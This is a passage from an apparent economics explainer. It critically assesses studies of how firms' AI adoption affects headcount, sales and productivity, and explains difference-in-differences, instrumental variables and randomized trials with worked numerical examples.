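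AI tools alone are unlikely to have caused growth on this scale. Heavy spenders have 27 employees on average, and a firm of that size would spend about $900 a month on AI at the average rate. A 10% rise in headcount would add nearly three people, at firms where the average salary is above $125,000. New money from investors would more easily explain both the hiring and the AI spending. About 34% of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may hire staff and buy AI subscriptions in the same quarter, and comparing it with a start-up that will raise money next year doesn't remove the effect of the new funding.

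The way the study sorts firms may also inflate the estimate. It divides a firm's spending in the first three months after adoption by its headcount in the month before adoption. Because the spending is measured after adoption, a firm can become a heavy spender because it is already growing. Errors in the headcount can add to the problem. If the online profiles show 10 employees at a firm that really has 12, its spending per employee looks 20% higher than it is, and the firm then appears to grow by 20% when the count is corrected. Kharazian and colleagues chose the earlier headcount so that AI couldn't affect it, which is sensible but doesn't protect against this error.

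In the public announcement, *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, Kharazian (2026) went further than the paper, writing that firms that adopt AI grow their headcount by 10.2%, but adding that heavy spenders drive the whole gain. The average across all adopters in the study is about 2.5%. Weighted by employees, it is roughly zero, because the heavy spenders employed only about 5% of the adopters' workers.

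Kharazian also advises young people to choose an employer that uses AI, because such firms are more likely to grow. That advice can be sound even if AI causes none of the growth, since a job seeker only needs to predict which firms will expand. But the advice to "keep at it", given to business owners who saw no gains from AI, makes sense only if AI causes the growth.

### Danmarks Nationalbank: adopters fall behind their own path

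Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found the opposite in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a study from Denmark's central bank. They compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. They took adoption data from an official survey and employment data from a register of every wage payment in the country. Studying only one group of adopters avoided the problem of different adoption dates.

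For each firm, they projected employment from its 2021–2022 trend and measured how far actual employment later departed from that projection, rather than comparing the two groups' growth directly. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' employment was about 6% below its projected level after two years and 11% below it by late 2025. The shortfall came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable.

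This method removes the kind of steady difference in growth that makes the Ramp result suspect. But it assumes that each firm would have stayed on its 2021–2022 path for almost three more years, and fast growth often fades. If adopters had been growing 4 percentage points a year faster than other firms and then slowed to the same rate for reasons unrelated to AI, they would be about 11% below their old path by late 2025. The shortfall would widen steadily, as it does in the Danish data, and would probably be larger at small firms, whose growth is more erratic.

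Checking the years before adoption can't rule out that a firm's earlier trend was about to fade. In *Prompting Change*, their June 2026 project slides, Bonin and colleagues interpret the flat line before 2023 as a sign of parallel trends. But subtracting a straight-line trend fitted to a firm's own data removes any slope from the period used for the fit, so the line would be flat either way.

Some details suggest that AI was a cause. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 25% below trend at adopters, compared with 7% in other occupations. Over-hiring of programmers in 2021 might also explain this pattern at small firms. The pattern at large adopters is harder to explain that way, because they moved employment from exposed to less exposed occupations while their total headcount stayed on trend.

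The estimate has stayed negative, but its size depends on the method. The June slides put the fall at about 8% over two years, or about 14% when the researchers reweighted non-adopters to resemble adopters in size and pay. Bonin and colleagues repeated the analysis with annual company accounts and could not rule out anything from a fall of 8% to a rise of 5%.

In a footnote to the paper, the researchers say they do not claim to have found causal effects, since a firm's overall strategy probably determines both its AI use and its hiring. The bank was less cautious in public. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said, "The transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark," but she also called the longer-term impact highly uncertain.

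### Why the signs differ

Most of the 21-point difference between the headline figures of +10% and −11% comes from how adoption is measured and which period is chosen. The American figure covers only heavy spenders and is an average over two years. The Danish figure covers any firm that says it uses AI and is an endpoint after almost three years. For all of Ramp's adopters, the two-year average is about +2.5%. If the Danish shortfall grew steadily to 6% over two years, it averaged about −3%. Comparing heavy spenders at the two-year mark, however, would make the difference much larger.

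The comparison group can account for the change of sign. Suppose headcounts in an industry grew as follows.

| | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 9% | 6% |
| Later adopters, before they adopt | 8% | 5% |
| Firms that never adopt | 2% | 2% |

The early adopters gain 4 points a year relative to firms that never adopt and 1 point relative to later adopters. They lose 3 points a year relative to their own earlier trend, as in the Danish study, while firms that never adopt stay on theirs. All three calculations are correct, but each depends on a different assumption about what the early adopters would have done without AI. The growth rates are plausible. By the Danish method, Ramp's median heavy spender would have had to keep growing about 7 points a year faster than firms that never adopted for the estimated effect to be zero.

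The effect of country is harder to assess, because neither team applied its method in the other's country. But Humlum and Vestergaard also studied Denmark, using the same employment register, and found no fall. By December 2024, total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots had changed by no more than 2% relative to other workplaces. Bonin and colleagues found adopters about 6% below trend at around the same time. Something other than country must explain the difference between these two Danish results.

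Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates may be small partly because their method pulls them towards zero. They asked about employers' policies in late 2024 but counted every month after November 2022 as "after", including months before some workplaces had begun to encourage chatbots. Their comparison group also used AI, since about 41% of workers had tried chatbots at work even where the employer did not promote them. However, they found no change in earnings when they looked separately at workers who were already using chatbots in 2023 and at daily users. They now rule out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2%, whereas an earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%.

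*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI adoption in Europe raised firms' labour productivity by 4% in the short run and left employment unchanged.

Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check what happened to profits because the company accounts they had ended in 2022. If pay and hours stayed the same, chatbots may have made staff more productive and the owners kept the gain, or there may have been no gain.

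### Small online sellers in China

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. It studies a leading Chinese e-commerce platform, where researchers could see sales directly. The platform built AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024 the system could write listings and edit product images and videos. From July it could also suggest products, compare a shop with its competitors and help with customer service. Sellers got one month free and then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

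Barwick and colleagues matched adopters with other sellers and compared how the two groups changed over time, focusing on sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% and the number of orders by 47.0%, so the average order value grew by only about 3%. Adopters also updated their products faster and spent less staff time on each order.

The design's strengths are that the platform's logs record actual use and that the low price makes it unlikely sellers needed high profits to afford AI.

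But the price also makes the result puzzling. With a 51.6% increase in sales, a shop selling 20,000 yuan of goods a month would sell about 10,000 yuan more for a 99-yuan subscription. If other sellers could expect a similar gain, it is strange that they didn't subscribe. They may not have known about the gain, or they may have had less to gain, in which case the estimate applies only to adopters. Alternatively, part of the increase may have another cause.

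The most likely source of bias in this comparison is the timing of adoption. A seller who is about to launch new products has a reason to start using a tool that writes listings. Sales would rise after the launch even if the seller had written every listing by hand, and matching on past sales wouldn't account for the planned launch. The data would look the same for a part-time seller who adopts the tool after deciding to put more effort into the shop.

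The records begin in October 2023, only six months before the first tools arrived. For the earliest adopters, six months is too short to show whether a shop's sales rise every spring. The short history also makes it harder to average out lucky and unlucky months when matching sellers whose sales vary a lot.

Competition could inflate the estimate too, because adopters and their matches sell on the same platform. If the matched sellers lost 10% of their sales to adopters, a true gain of about 36% would appear as 51.6%. Barwick and colleagues conclude from market-level data that AI expanded total sales instead of just moving them between sellers. They also report that estimates using an instrument confirm the gain, which would resolve the timing objection if the instrument is sound.

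### Ten American banks

An estimate isn't causal just because it reverses the sign of an earlier association. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) gives two estimates of generative AI's effect on American banks' return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of the owners' capital. In the first, AI use is associated with a return 0.42 percentage points higher. In the second, adoption lowers the return by 4.28 points. Kikuchi interprets the first as selection, since strong banks adopt AI, and the second as the true short-run cost of installing it.

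The second estimate uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights non-adopters unequally so that their average follows the adopters' path as closely as possible before adoption. It also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict later ones. In principle, this helps when the unweighted trends of adopters and non-adopters aren't parallel.

The estimate compares only 10 adopters with 36 other banks. A bank counts as an adopter if its regulatory filings mention certain keywords, including "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", terms banks used long before ChatGPT. A fall of 4.28 points in return on equity would also be very large, since the average in the data is 10.8%.

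Kikuchi treats the release of ChatGPT as an outside shock, although it became available to every bank at once and each bank chose whether to write about it. Treatment begins in the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and other regional banks came under pressure. If the 10 adopters were more exposed to that crisis than the 36 other banks, the estimated effect of AI would include the extra damage.

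The paper's quarter-by-quarter results conflict with its main finding. By Kikuchi's criterion, the difference between adopters and their weighted comparison group should be close to zero before adoption. But adopters' return on equity was 3.1 points lower in the quarter before they first mentioned AI, and it improved once they mentioned it. Kikuchi attributes the earlier decline to preparatory spending on AI. The same pattern would appear if banks began talking about AI while recovering from a bad year.

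The first estimate, like the second, follows banks over time. It includes a fixed effect for each bank, so a permanent advantage can't explain the 0.42 points. The difference between the two estimates therefore doesn't measure the amount of selection bias.

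## Using differences in adoption that firms did not choose

Matching and difference-in-differences can't remove the bias from firms like the parcel carrier, which chose to adopt AI just before its profit would have risen anyway. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that makes some firms more likely than others to adopt AI but affects their profit only through adoption.

Suppose a technical college starts teaching AI, and 500 of the invented industry's 1,000 firms happen to be nearby. Half of the nearby firms adopt AI, compared with 30% of the others, so there are still 400 adopters. In the year shown below, cheaper energy also adds 0.3 points to every firm's margin, so the average margin would be 9.9% without AI.

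| | Firms | Share using AI | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the college | 500 | 50% | 10.4% |
| Elsewhere | 500 | 30% | 10.2% |

The estimated return is the difference in outcome divided by the difference in adoption:

(10.4 − 10.2) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 point

For every 100 firms nearby, the college produced 20 extra adopters and raised the average margin by 0.2 points, so each extra adopter must have gained 1 point. The calculation compares all firms near the college with all firms elsewhere, whether or not they use AI, so it no longer matters that adopters are stronger firms than the rest.

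The method needs two conditions. Relevance means that the instrument changes adoption, which an analyst can check by comparing the two adoption rates, 50% and 30%. Exclusion means that being near the college affects margins only through AI. This condition fails if the graduates also improve ordinary work, or if the college's founders picked a prosperous area. Data can cast doubt on exclusion but can't prove it, because nobody can observe how the nearby firms would have done without the college.

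Small failures of exclusion do a lot of damage. Suppose the graduates also negotiate better prices from suppliers, which adds 0.2 points to the margin of every nearby firm, with or without AI. Margins near the college are then 10.6%, and the estimate doubles:

estimate = true return + direct effect / difference in adoption

2 = 1 + 0.2 / 0.2

If the college had moved adoption by 2 percentage points instead of 20, the same direct effect would have added 10 points to the estimate.

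### Whose return it is

Of the 500 firms near the college, 150 would have adopted AI anyway and 250 still don't use it. The other 100 adopted it because of the college, and the formula gives the average effect on only those 100. Economists call this the local average treatment effect, or local effect for short, and the 100 firms compliers. The formula also assumes that the college didn't deter any firm from adopting AI.

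None of this matters if every adopter gains 1 point. But suppose the firms that would have adopted anyway gain 2 points each, while the compliers lose 2 points because they had no good use for AI. The industry has 300 adopters of the first kind and 100 of the second, so the effect on adopters is still

(300 × 2 − 100 × 2) / 400 = 1 point

while the instrument gives −2 points. Both numbers are right. An investor valuing the firms that already use AI needs the first, and a government thinking of opening another college needs the second.

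### Weak instruments

Economists call an instrument weak if it barely changes adoption. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies chance differences and any effect the instrument has on profits other than through adoption.

Even using the college, which changes adoption a lot, the estimate is imprecise in a small industry. If margins vary as widely as before, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of 500 firms has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Dividing by 0.2 gives a standard error of about 3 points for the estimated return, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +7. With 300,000 firms it would run from about 0.6 to 1.4, so more data helps here, although it didn't help with selection bias.

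Weak instruments also bring back selection bias. If the college hardly affects adoption, most of the difference in adoption between the two groups arises by chance, because one group happens to contain more of the strong firms that would adopt anyway. Dividing the difference in profits by that difference in adoption moves the estimate back towards the simple comparison of adopters with other firms.

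Researchers usually measure an instrument's strength with the first-stage F-statistic. With one instrument, this is the squared ratio of the instrument's estimated effect on adoption to that estimate's standard error. A common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic should be at least 10, but ordinary confidence intervals can be too narrow even when it is somewhat higher.

### American factories and the missing AI expert

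McElheran and colleagues found the largest estimated losses from AI by applying an instrument to data on about 28,500 American manufacturing plants in the 2021 Census survey. On average, these plants had about 170 workers, were 29 years old and made $11 million in profit. The researchers combined each plant's answers about AI into an index, measured in standard deviations.

Their plain estimate, that TFP is 1.33% lower for each standard deviation increase in AI use, already controls for other analytics software, computer equipment, cloud spending, management practices, workers' education, union membership, plant age, capital stock and type of production.

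They based the instrument on a question about what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. About 43% of plants blamed cost, 28% saw no use for it and 12% named a lack of AI expertise. The instrument is the *absence* of that last answer. McElheran and colleagues argue that AI expertise is a specific skill that has little to do with how well someone runs a factory. Most of the plant managers who responded had been in the job for over five years, so their firms are unlikely to have hired them for their AI expertise.

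Plants that didn't name this barrier scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index. They also had about 6% lower value added per worker, which is output after subtracting purchased inputs. The study works in logarithms, and the formula gives

−0.0639 / 0.0827 = −0.77

or 54% lower labour productivity for each standard deviation of AI use. Once the capital stock is among the controls, the estimate is a 44% fall in TFP, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 65%. The estimated loss in profit is $11.3 million, which would wipe out the average plant's profit.

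A weak instrument isn't the main problem. The published numbers imply an F-statistic of about 23, and the 6% productivity gap between the two groups of plants is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why 44% is hard to believe

McElheran and colleagues interpret the estimated 44% fall in productivity as a local effect on marginal adopters, not as the effect AI would have on a typical plant. These adopters, about 3% of the sample, took up AI only because expertise was no obstacle. They were more likely than average to belong to larger firms and to spend heavily on cloud computing, but much less likely to be highly digitalised, so they may have lacked the data that AI needs. The plants with the most to gain would have adopted AI anyway, so the instrument does not capture its effect on them.

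They add that errors in measuring AI use shrink the plain estimate. They also compare the size of the loss with the result of an Indian field experiment, in which improving management by one standard deviation raised TFP by about 60%.

Measurement error can't explain much of the gap. Random error alone would shrink a 44% loss to 1.33% only if it made up about 98% of the variation in measured AI use that remains after the controls. Selection bias is also an unlikely explanation. If the 44% loss applied to all plants, those with one standard deviation more AI use would need to have been over 75% more productive than the others before counting AI's effect. But in the same data, plants with higher productivity in 2019 were no more likely to use AI in 2021.

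The local effect is the better explanation, but it implies very large losses. If the 3% of plants that changed their decision accounted for the whole 6% gap in value added per worker, their own value added per worker would have fallen by nearly 90%. The implied loss would be smaller if expertise also led plants already using AI to use more of it.

The usual objection to this instrument is that plants with AI expertise may also have other skills, such as good engineering, that raise productivity directly. McElheran and colleagues control for management practices and the share of workers with degrees, which covers some of those skills. Any remaining bias would make plants with expertise look more productive, so correcting it would make the estimated loss larger.

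Bias in the other direction is more worrying. Plants that don't name a lack of expertise as a barrier may still lack it, and only 5.5% of plants reported no barriers at all. A manager who has never looked into AI has no reason to name this barrier, but a manager at a well-run plant may name it after trying to plan an AI project. If the plants naming it were about 5% more productive for such reasons, the true effect of AI on TFP would be zero.

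The study's other results fit this suspicion. With the same instrument, McElheran and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use cuts employment by 43% and, at plants over 25 years old, sharply reduces the use of structured management practices. They attribute about half of the older plants' TFP loss to this decline in management. These estimates rest on the same comparison of plants, so they also imply that the plants naming the barrier had more workers, higher profits and, among older plants, better management, as we would expect if better-run plants were more likely to name it.

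McElheran and colleagues tested the exclusion assumption, that the instrument affects productivity only through AI, on single-plant firms and on job shops, which make small custom batches. Expertise made no clear difference to AI use in either group, so if the assumption holds, neither should show a productivity gap. The estimated gaps were only 1% and 2%, but the margin of error was about 6 points in each case, so neither estimate rules out a gap as large as the 6% in the full sample.

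They also tried a different answer to the same survey question, that AI was "widely or increasingly used" at the plant, as a placebo instrument. The estimated effect on productivity was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. So instruments based on this question don't automatically produce estimated losses, but the contrast shows that the estimate depends heavily on which plants an instrument singles out.

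A method that doesn't use the instrument gives better support for a short-run loss. McElheran and colleagues followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a fall of 2.6% in sales and 1.9% in value added, relative to each firm's own past. They estimate that the effect was positive for young firms and turned negative at about 13 years old, and that the loss was smaller for firms with a strategy of expanding into new markets. The early adopters that survived went on to grow faster than other firms.

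Two different comparisons therefore support a short-run loss of one or two percent, while the 44% figure depends on a doubtful instrument. McElheran and colleagues write that they aren't seeking definitive causal estimates, but they conclude that early AI adoption "robustly causes" productivity losses.

### Hiring from universities strong in AI

An instrument is easier to defend if it dates from before firms cared about AI. Babina and colleagues built one from the universities where firms had recruited by 2010, a couple of years before commercial interest in AI took off. Skilled staff were scarce, so a firm that already hired from universities with many AI researchers could find AI specialists more easily later on. For each firm,

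exposure = sum over universities of (share of its technical staff who graduated there × 1 if the university is strong in AI, otherwise 0)

A university counts as strong in AI if it was in the top 5% by number of AI researchers in 2005–2009. A firm with 30% of its scientists and engineers from such universities scores 0.3.

The plain comparison covers 1,052 listed American firms outside the technology sector. From 2010 to 2018, firms whose share of AI staff grew by one standard deviation more had 19.5% more sales growth. With the instrument and all the controls, the figure was about 32%. Employment and market value rose by similar amounts.

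Because these universities are good at other things too, Babina and colleagues controlled for each firm's ties to universities strong in the rest of computer science and to the ten highest-ranked universities. They also found that firms with more exposure hadn't grown faster before 2010, and hadn't been shifting their recruitment towards universities strong in AI in the preceding five years.

These checks are much better than a manager's opinion about barriers, but like pre-trend tests, they can't detect an advantage that began after 2010. Graduates of the same universities may have been unusually good at cloud software or online retail, which also spread in the 2010s. Location also seems to matter. When Babina and colleagues compared only firms in the same state, the estimated effect on sales fell by about a third, from 0.47 to 0.32 in logarithms. Comparing firms within smaller areas could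 lower it further.

The instrument is strong enough to use, with F-statistics from 12.7 to 19.5, but it doesn't give a precise answer. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on sales runs from about 2% to 61%. Babina and colleagues point out that the estimates with and without the instrument don't differ statistically.

Firms that invested more in AI grew faster, but their costs rose about as fast as their sales, and they showed no gain in sales per worker or TFP. Babina and colleagues say they aren't measuring the return on investment in AI, since a firm that hires AI staff to create products must also spend on everything else those products need.

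### The same instrument applied to patents

Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, used the same university ties to study innovation. They followed 2,600 listed American firms that had filed patents and identified 518 AI adopters from records of installed software. Their plain estimates compare each firm with its own past and with firms that hadn't yet adopted AI. The coefficient on patents is about 0.15, which in their multiplicative model means 14% more patents one year after adoption and 19% more after three years.

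With the instrument, the coefficient is 6.1. That implies about 450 times as many patents, which is too large to plausibly be the effect of AI. A firm that would otherwise have filed 10 patents a year would file around 4,500.

The two estimates make different comparisons. A firm's university ties in 2010 don't change over time, so a fixed effect for each firm would absorb them completely. Acharya and colleagues therefore replaced the firm effects with industry effects, so the instrumented estimate compares different firms within an industry. The sample also fell from about 60,700 observations to 6,300. Their equation doesn't control for firm size and omits the earlier study's control for universities strong in the rest of computer science. A large company with a famous research laboratory probably recruits from universities strong in AI and files thousands of patents, and would do both even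 if it didn't use AI.

The instrumented effect on patents is still positive and significant, and Acharya and colleagues conclude from this that their results are robust. A better conclusion is that exclusion has failed for patents, so the matching signs do not support the plain estimate.

The plain estimate failed a placebo test. When the researchers randomly assigned imaginary adoption dates to firms that never adopted AI, the supposed adopters' patents fell by about 19%, a statistically significant drop where there should have been no effect. The researchers also report higher TFP at adopters and extrapolate from it to the whole economy, but those estimates don't use the instrument.

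### When correcting for selection raises the estimate

If strong firms adopt AI first, the plain estimate is too high, and using a valid instrument should lower it. In the invented industry, the estimate falls from 5 points to 1. The estimates for sales and patents rose instead.

| | Plain estimate | Instrumented estimate |
|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues: TFP | −1.3% | −44% |
| Babina and colleagues: sales | +19.5% | +32% |
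| Acharya and colleagues: patents | +14% to +19% | about 450 times as many |

A higher estimate with the instrument is harmless if struggling firms were the most eager to adopt AI, because the plain estimate was then too low. Babina and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which firms with poor growth prospects have less to lose by trying AI. The higher estimate can also reflect a local effect, if the firms whose adoption depended on the instrument had more to gain than other adopters. For example, a firm held back only by a shortage of specialists might already have excellent uses for AI.

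Another common explanation is that an instrument corrects for errors in measuring AI. That works if the errors are random and AI use is a quantity, such as spending. It doesn't work for yes-or-no labels. Suppose the survey of the invented industry again mislabels 100 of the 400 adopters and 100 of the 600 other firms, at the same rates near the college and elsewhere. The measured difference in adoption shrinks from 20 percentage points to 11.7, but the difference in margins is still 0.2 points, so the estimate is

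0.2 / 0.117 = 1.7 points

The instrument removes the selection bias but overstates the return by about 70%. The AI index in the manufacturing study adds up yes-or-no answers, so that study may also overstate the return, though by less.

The interval for the sales estimate is wide enough that chance could explain the increase. Chance can't explain the increase for patents, and neither can mislabelling or an unusual group of compliers. When an instrumented estimate is many times the plain one, the first suspect is usually a failure of exclusion, because dividing by a small difference in adoption magnifies any effect the instrument has on the outcome through other channels.

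### AI staff and productivity since 2018

More recent data link AI to productivity as well as growth. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) again measure AI investment by the skilled staff a firm employs, now including people who work with generative AI and AI agents. They find that AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not in the previous decade.

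Long (2026) gives the size of the gains in *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*, an article for the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank. When a firm's share of AI staff grew by one standard deviation more, its TFP growth from 2018 to 2024 was 7.5 percentage points higher and its growth in sales per worker was 6.2 points higher. That is roughly one extra point a year. Babina adds in a summary of the research that the gains build up over several years.

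The proposed cause is organisation capital, meaning durable knowledge that a firm owns and keeps in its systems, data and routines. For example, an insurer might use AI to turn its best underwriters' judgement into a tool that every office can use. About 58% of AI jobs build this kind of capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. The productivity gains were concentrated in those AI jobs and were especially strong at firms that started with little organisation capital.

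This evidence only partly supports a causal reading. According to Long, acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and shocks from the pandemic or to particular industries don't explain the result. The lack of a link in the previous decade also favors a causal reading, because firms that were simply better run should have pulled ahead then too.

But the finding is still an association between two changes that firms chose to make. Suppose a retailer replaces its old stock-control system, closes its worst shops and hires a team of AI specialists, all under one plan. Its productivity would rise along with its AI staff even if the specialists achieved nothing, and nobody could detect this from its earlier trend. Many of the new AI jobs would also involve building systems and recording how the firm works, so the evidence on organisation capital doesn't exclude this explanation.

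The result is good evidence that the relationship between AI and productivity changed after 2018. The 7.5 points do not predict what a firm would gain by hiring more specialists, and they are even less useful for predicting what a small firm would gain by subscribing to a chatbot.

### Ireland: small gains on average

Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, studied a broader range of businesses. They applied matching and difference-in-differences to data on Irish firms from 2013 to 2024 and found that the average productivity gain from AI was small, slow to arrive and short-lived. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* reports a more encouraging result for European firms, a short-run gain of 4%.

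Among the Irish firms, the gains were larger, came sooner and lasted longer for those that used AI in marketing, administration or computer security, or to automate workflows. These firms may have picked better uses for AI, or they may have been better at adopting technology in general. Dividing firms into many groups also makes it more likely that some groups will show large gains by chance.

An instrumented study of Irish firms could find a very different average effect without contradicting this study. Siedschlag and Duran estimate the effect on all the firms that adopted, while an instrument would give the effect on firms whose decision it changed. In the college example, those two effects were 1 and −2 points. To compare such studies fairly, a reader would need to know what the instrument was, and how many and what kind of firms changed their decision because of it. Without that information,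 a larger instrumented estimate is no reason to discard the smaller one.

### Judging an instrument

It helps to first look at the difference in outcomes before it is divided by the instrument's effect on adoption. "AI cuts labour productivity by 54%" is hard to assess, but "plants that didn't complain about a lack of AI expertise were 6% less productive" leads readers to ask why else those plants might differ. Multiplying an instrumented estimate by the instrument's effect on adoption recovers this smaller number. If those plants would have been 6% less productive for reasons unrelated to AI, that would explain the whole result.

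The university ties date from 2010, so later AI use can't have caused them. But the manufacturing plants reported their barriers in 2021, when some already used AI. A plant that had hired an expert to install its system would no longer report a lack of expertise, so adoption could have affected the instrument.

If older accounts exist, the analyst should compare the two groups' margins from before AI arrived. Suppose firms near the college already had margins 0.2 points higher before it taught AI. Something other than AI would then explain the whole difference, and the estimated return of 1 point would not be evidence of AI's effect. As with a pre-trend test, finding no earlier difference means little if the data are imprecise.

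Exclusion also has to hold for each outcome separately. Ties to research universities might have little direct effect on a retailer's sales but a large one on a manufacturer's patents. An earlier study's successful use of an instrument for one outcome is therefore weak support for using it for another.

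## Running experiments and reading them at the level of the firm

A nearby college may help firms in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide which firms can use AI. A firm's chance of being picked then doesn't depend on how well it is managed or whether it is about to win a big contract, so any difference between the groups before the picked firms start using AI is due to chance.

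Suppose no firm in the invented industry uses AI yet. Without it, 400 of the 1,000 firms would have a 12% profit margin and 600 would have an 8% margin, for an average of 9.6%. Researchers choose 500 firms at random and offer them an AI system that the other 500 can't buy. The system adds 1 percentage point to the margin of any firm that uses it, and 80% of the firms offered it use it. The average margin is then 10.4% among all the firms offered the system, compared with 9.6% among the rest.

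effect of the offer = 10.4% − 9.6% = 0.8 points

effect of use = 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 point

Economists call the 0.8 points the intention-to-treat effect. It is an average over all 500 firms that received an offer, including the 100 that ignored it, so a government can use it to estimate what a programme of such offers would achieve. The second line repeats the college calculation with the lottery as the instrument, and relies on the assumption that an offer has no effect on a firm that ignores it.

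Comparing the users with the firms that turned down the offer would be a mistake. If all the strong firms accepted and a third of the weaker ones refused, the users would earn 11% and the refusers 8%, and most of that 3-point gap would be selection bias.

Profit is also a noisy outcome. If margins vary as widely as before, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.8 points runs from about −0.4 to 2.0. The researchers would need about 4,900 firms for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If only 40% of firms took up the offer, its effect would halve and the researchers would need four times as many firms. This helps explain why most AI experiments measure how long people take on a task instead of tracking firms' accounts.

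### The selection that remains

Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial alike, but the firms in the trial may still differ from the rest of the industry. Suppose 200 firms in the industry would gain 3 points each from AI and the other 800 would gain half a point, so the average is 1 point. If only those 200 firms volunteer, the measured gain will be 3 points, which is correct for them but three times the industry average.

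*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which AI-assisted diagnosis improves patients' outcomes. The result supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow used in that trial, and extending it to another hospital takes further evidence. A trial's result also covers only the outcome measured, so a finding that AI summaries save doctors time doesn't establish that the summaries are accurate.

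Firms that drop out after the draw can distort the result more, because they can make the two groups differ again. Suppose AI goes badly at 50 of the firms with an offer, and those firms earn only 4% and stop answering the researchers' questions. The remaining 450 earn 11.1% on average, so the effect of the offer appears to be 1.5 points instead of 0.8. Careful researchers therefore try to collect results from every firm they assigned, including those that gave up on AI.

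### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran one of the few trials that measure profit, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In 2023 they gave 322 Kenyan business owners a free AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another 318 owners received links to standard business training guides. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Their businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls.

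About 88% of the owners who were offered the adviser asked it something. The median user sent eight or nine messages.

The researchers could not distinguish the average effect on revenue and profit from zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Otis and colleagues (2024) estimated it at 0.05 standard deviations of an index combining the two, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. They equated the estimate with a gain of roughly 3% to 4%. By the same conversion, the interval runs from a loss of around 5% to a gain of more than 10%, so a worthwhile return is still possible. Dividing by the take-up rate to get the effect of use raises the estimate only from 0.05 to 0.06.

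The average combines weaker and stronger businesses, which the researchers had planned to compare before they saw the results. Businesses that had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those above it may have done over 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the harm (p = 0.02) than for the benefit (p = 0.09), with both p-values corrected for testing several effects at once.

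The reason the adviser hurt weaker businesses is less clear. In 2024, Otis and colleagues suggested that the owners of these businesses had asked about harder problems. The published version instead attributes the difference in results between weaker and stronger businesses to which advice the owners chose to follow. Among the weaker businesses, about 53% of owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, compared with 41% of those without it. The stronger businesses showed no such increase. Price cuts could well explain the losses, but nobody randomised which advice the owners followed, so this explanation is open to the usual doubts about selection.

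The Facebook advertisement used to recruit owners didn't mention AI, so it didn't attract AI enthusiasts in particular. Owners had to complete three surveys and pass attention checks before they were randomly assigned to a group, and 97% of those assigned completed every later survey. Losing people before assignment narrows the population the result describes, but it can't make the two groups differ.

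However, the control group also included AI users. More than a third of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week. For them, the trial measured the effect of adding a tailored adviser to a chatbot they already had.

### Teaching start-ups where to use AI

A more recent trial found a much larger effect on revenue. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied 515 start-ups in an online accelerator run by the business school INSEAD. The start-ups whose founders attended workshops on reorganising a business around AI generated 1.9 times as much revenue as the control group. They also found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. They said they needed 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour didn't change.

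According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, both the treated and the control start-ups received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. Only the treated firms studied cases of companies that had rebuilt their production around AI, while the control firms attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The experiment therefore estimates the return to knowing where to use AI among firms that already have it, not the return to AI itself.

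Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that the researchers also used the random assignment as an instrument, and estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. Treated firms found 2.7 more uses on average, and a 26% increase compounded 2.7 times gives the same factor of 1.9.

Attributing the workshops' effect on revenue to uses of AI requires an exclusion assumption, that the workshops affected revenue only through those uses. That is doubtful here. One case described a firm that sold its service early and put off raising venture capital. A founder could copy that strategy and earn revenue sooner without finding a new use for AI. The 1.9 would still be a sound estimate of the workshops' effect, but the 26% would overstate AI's effect.

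Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. The top tenth of the 255 treated firms is only about 25 companies, so a few breakout successes in one group by chance could change the estimate a lot. A typical founder can probably expect much less than a doubling of revenue.

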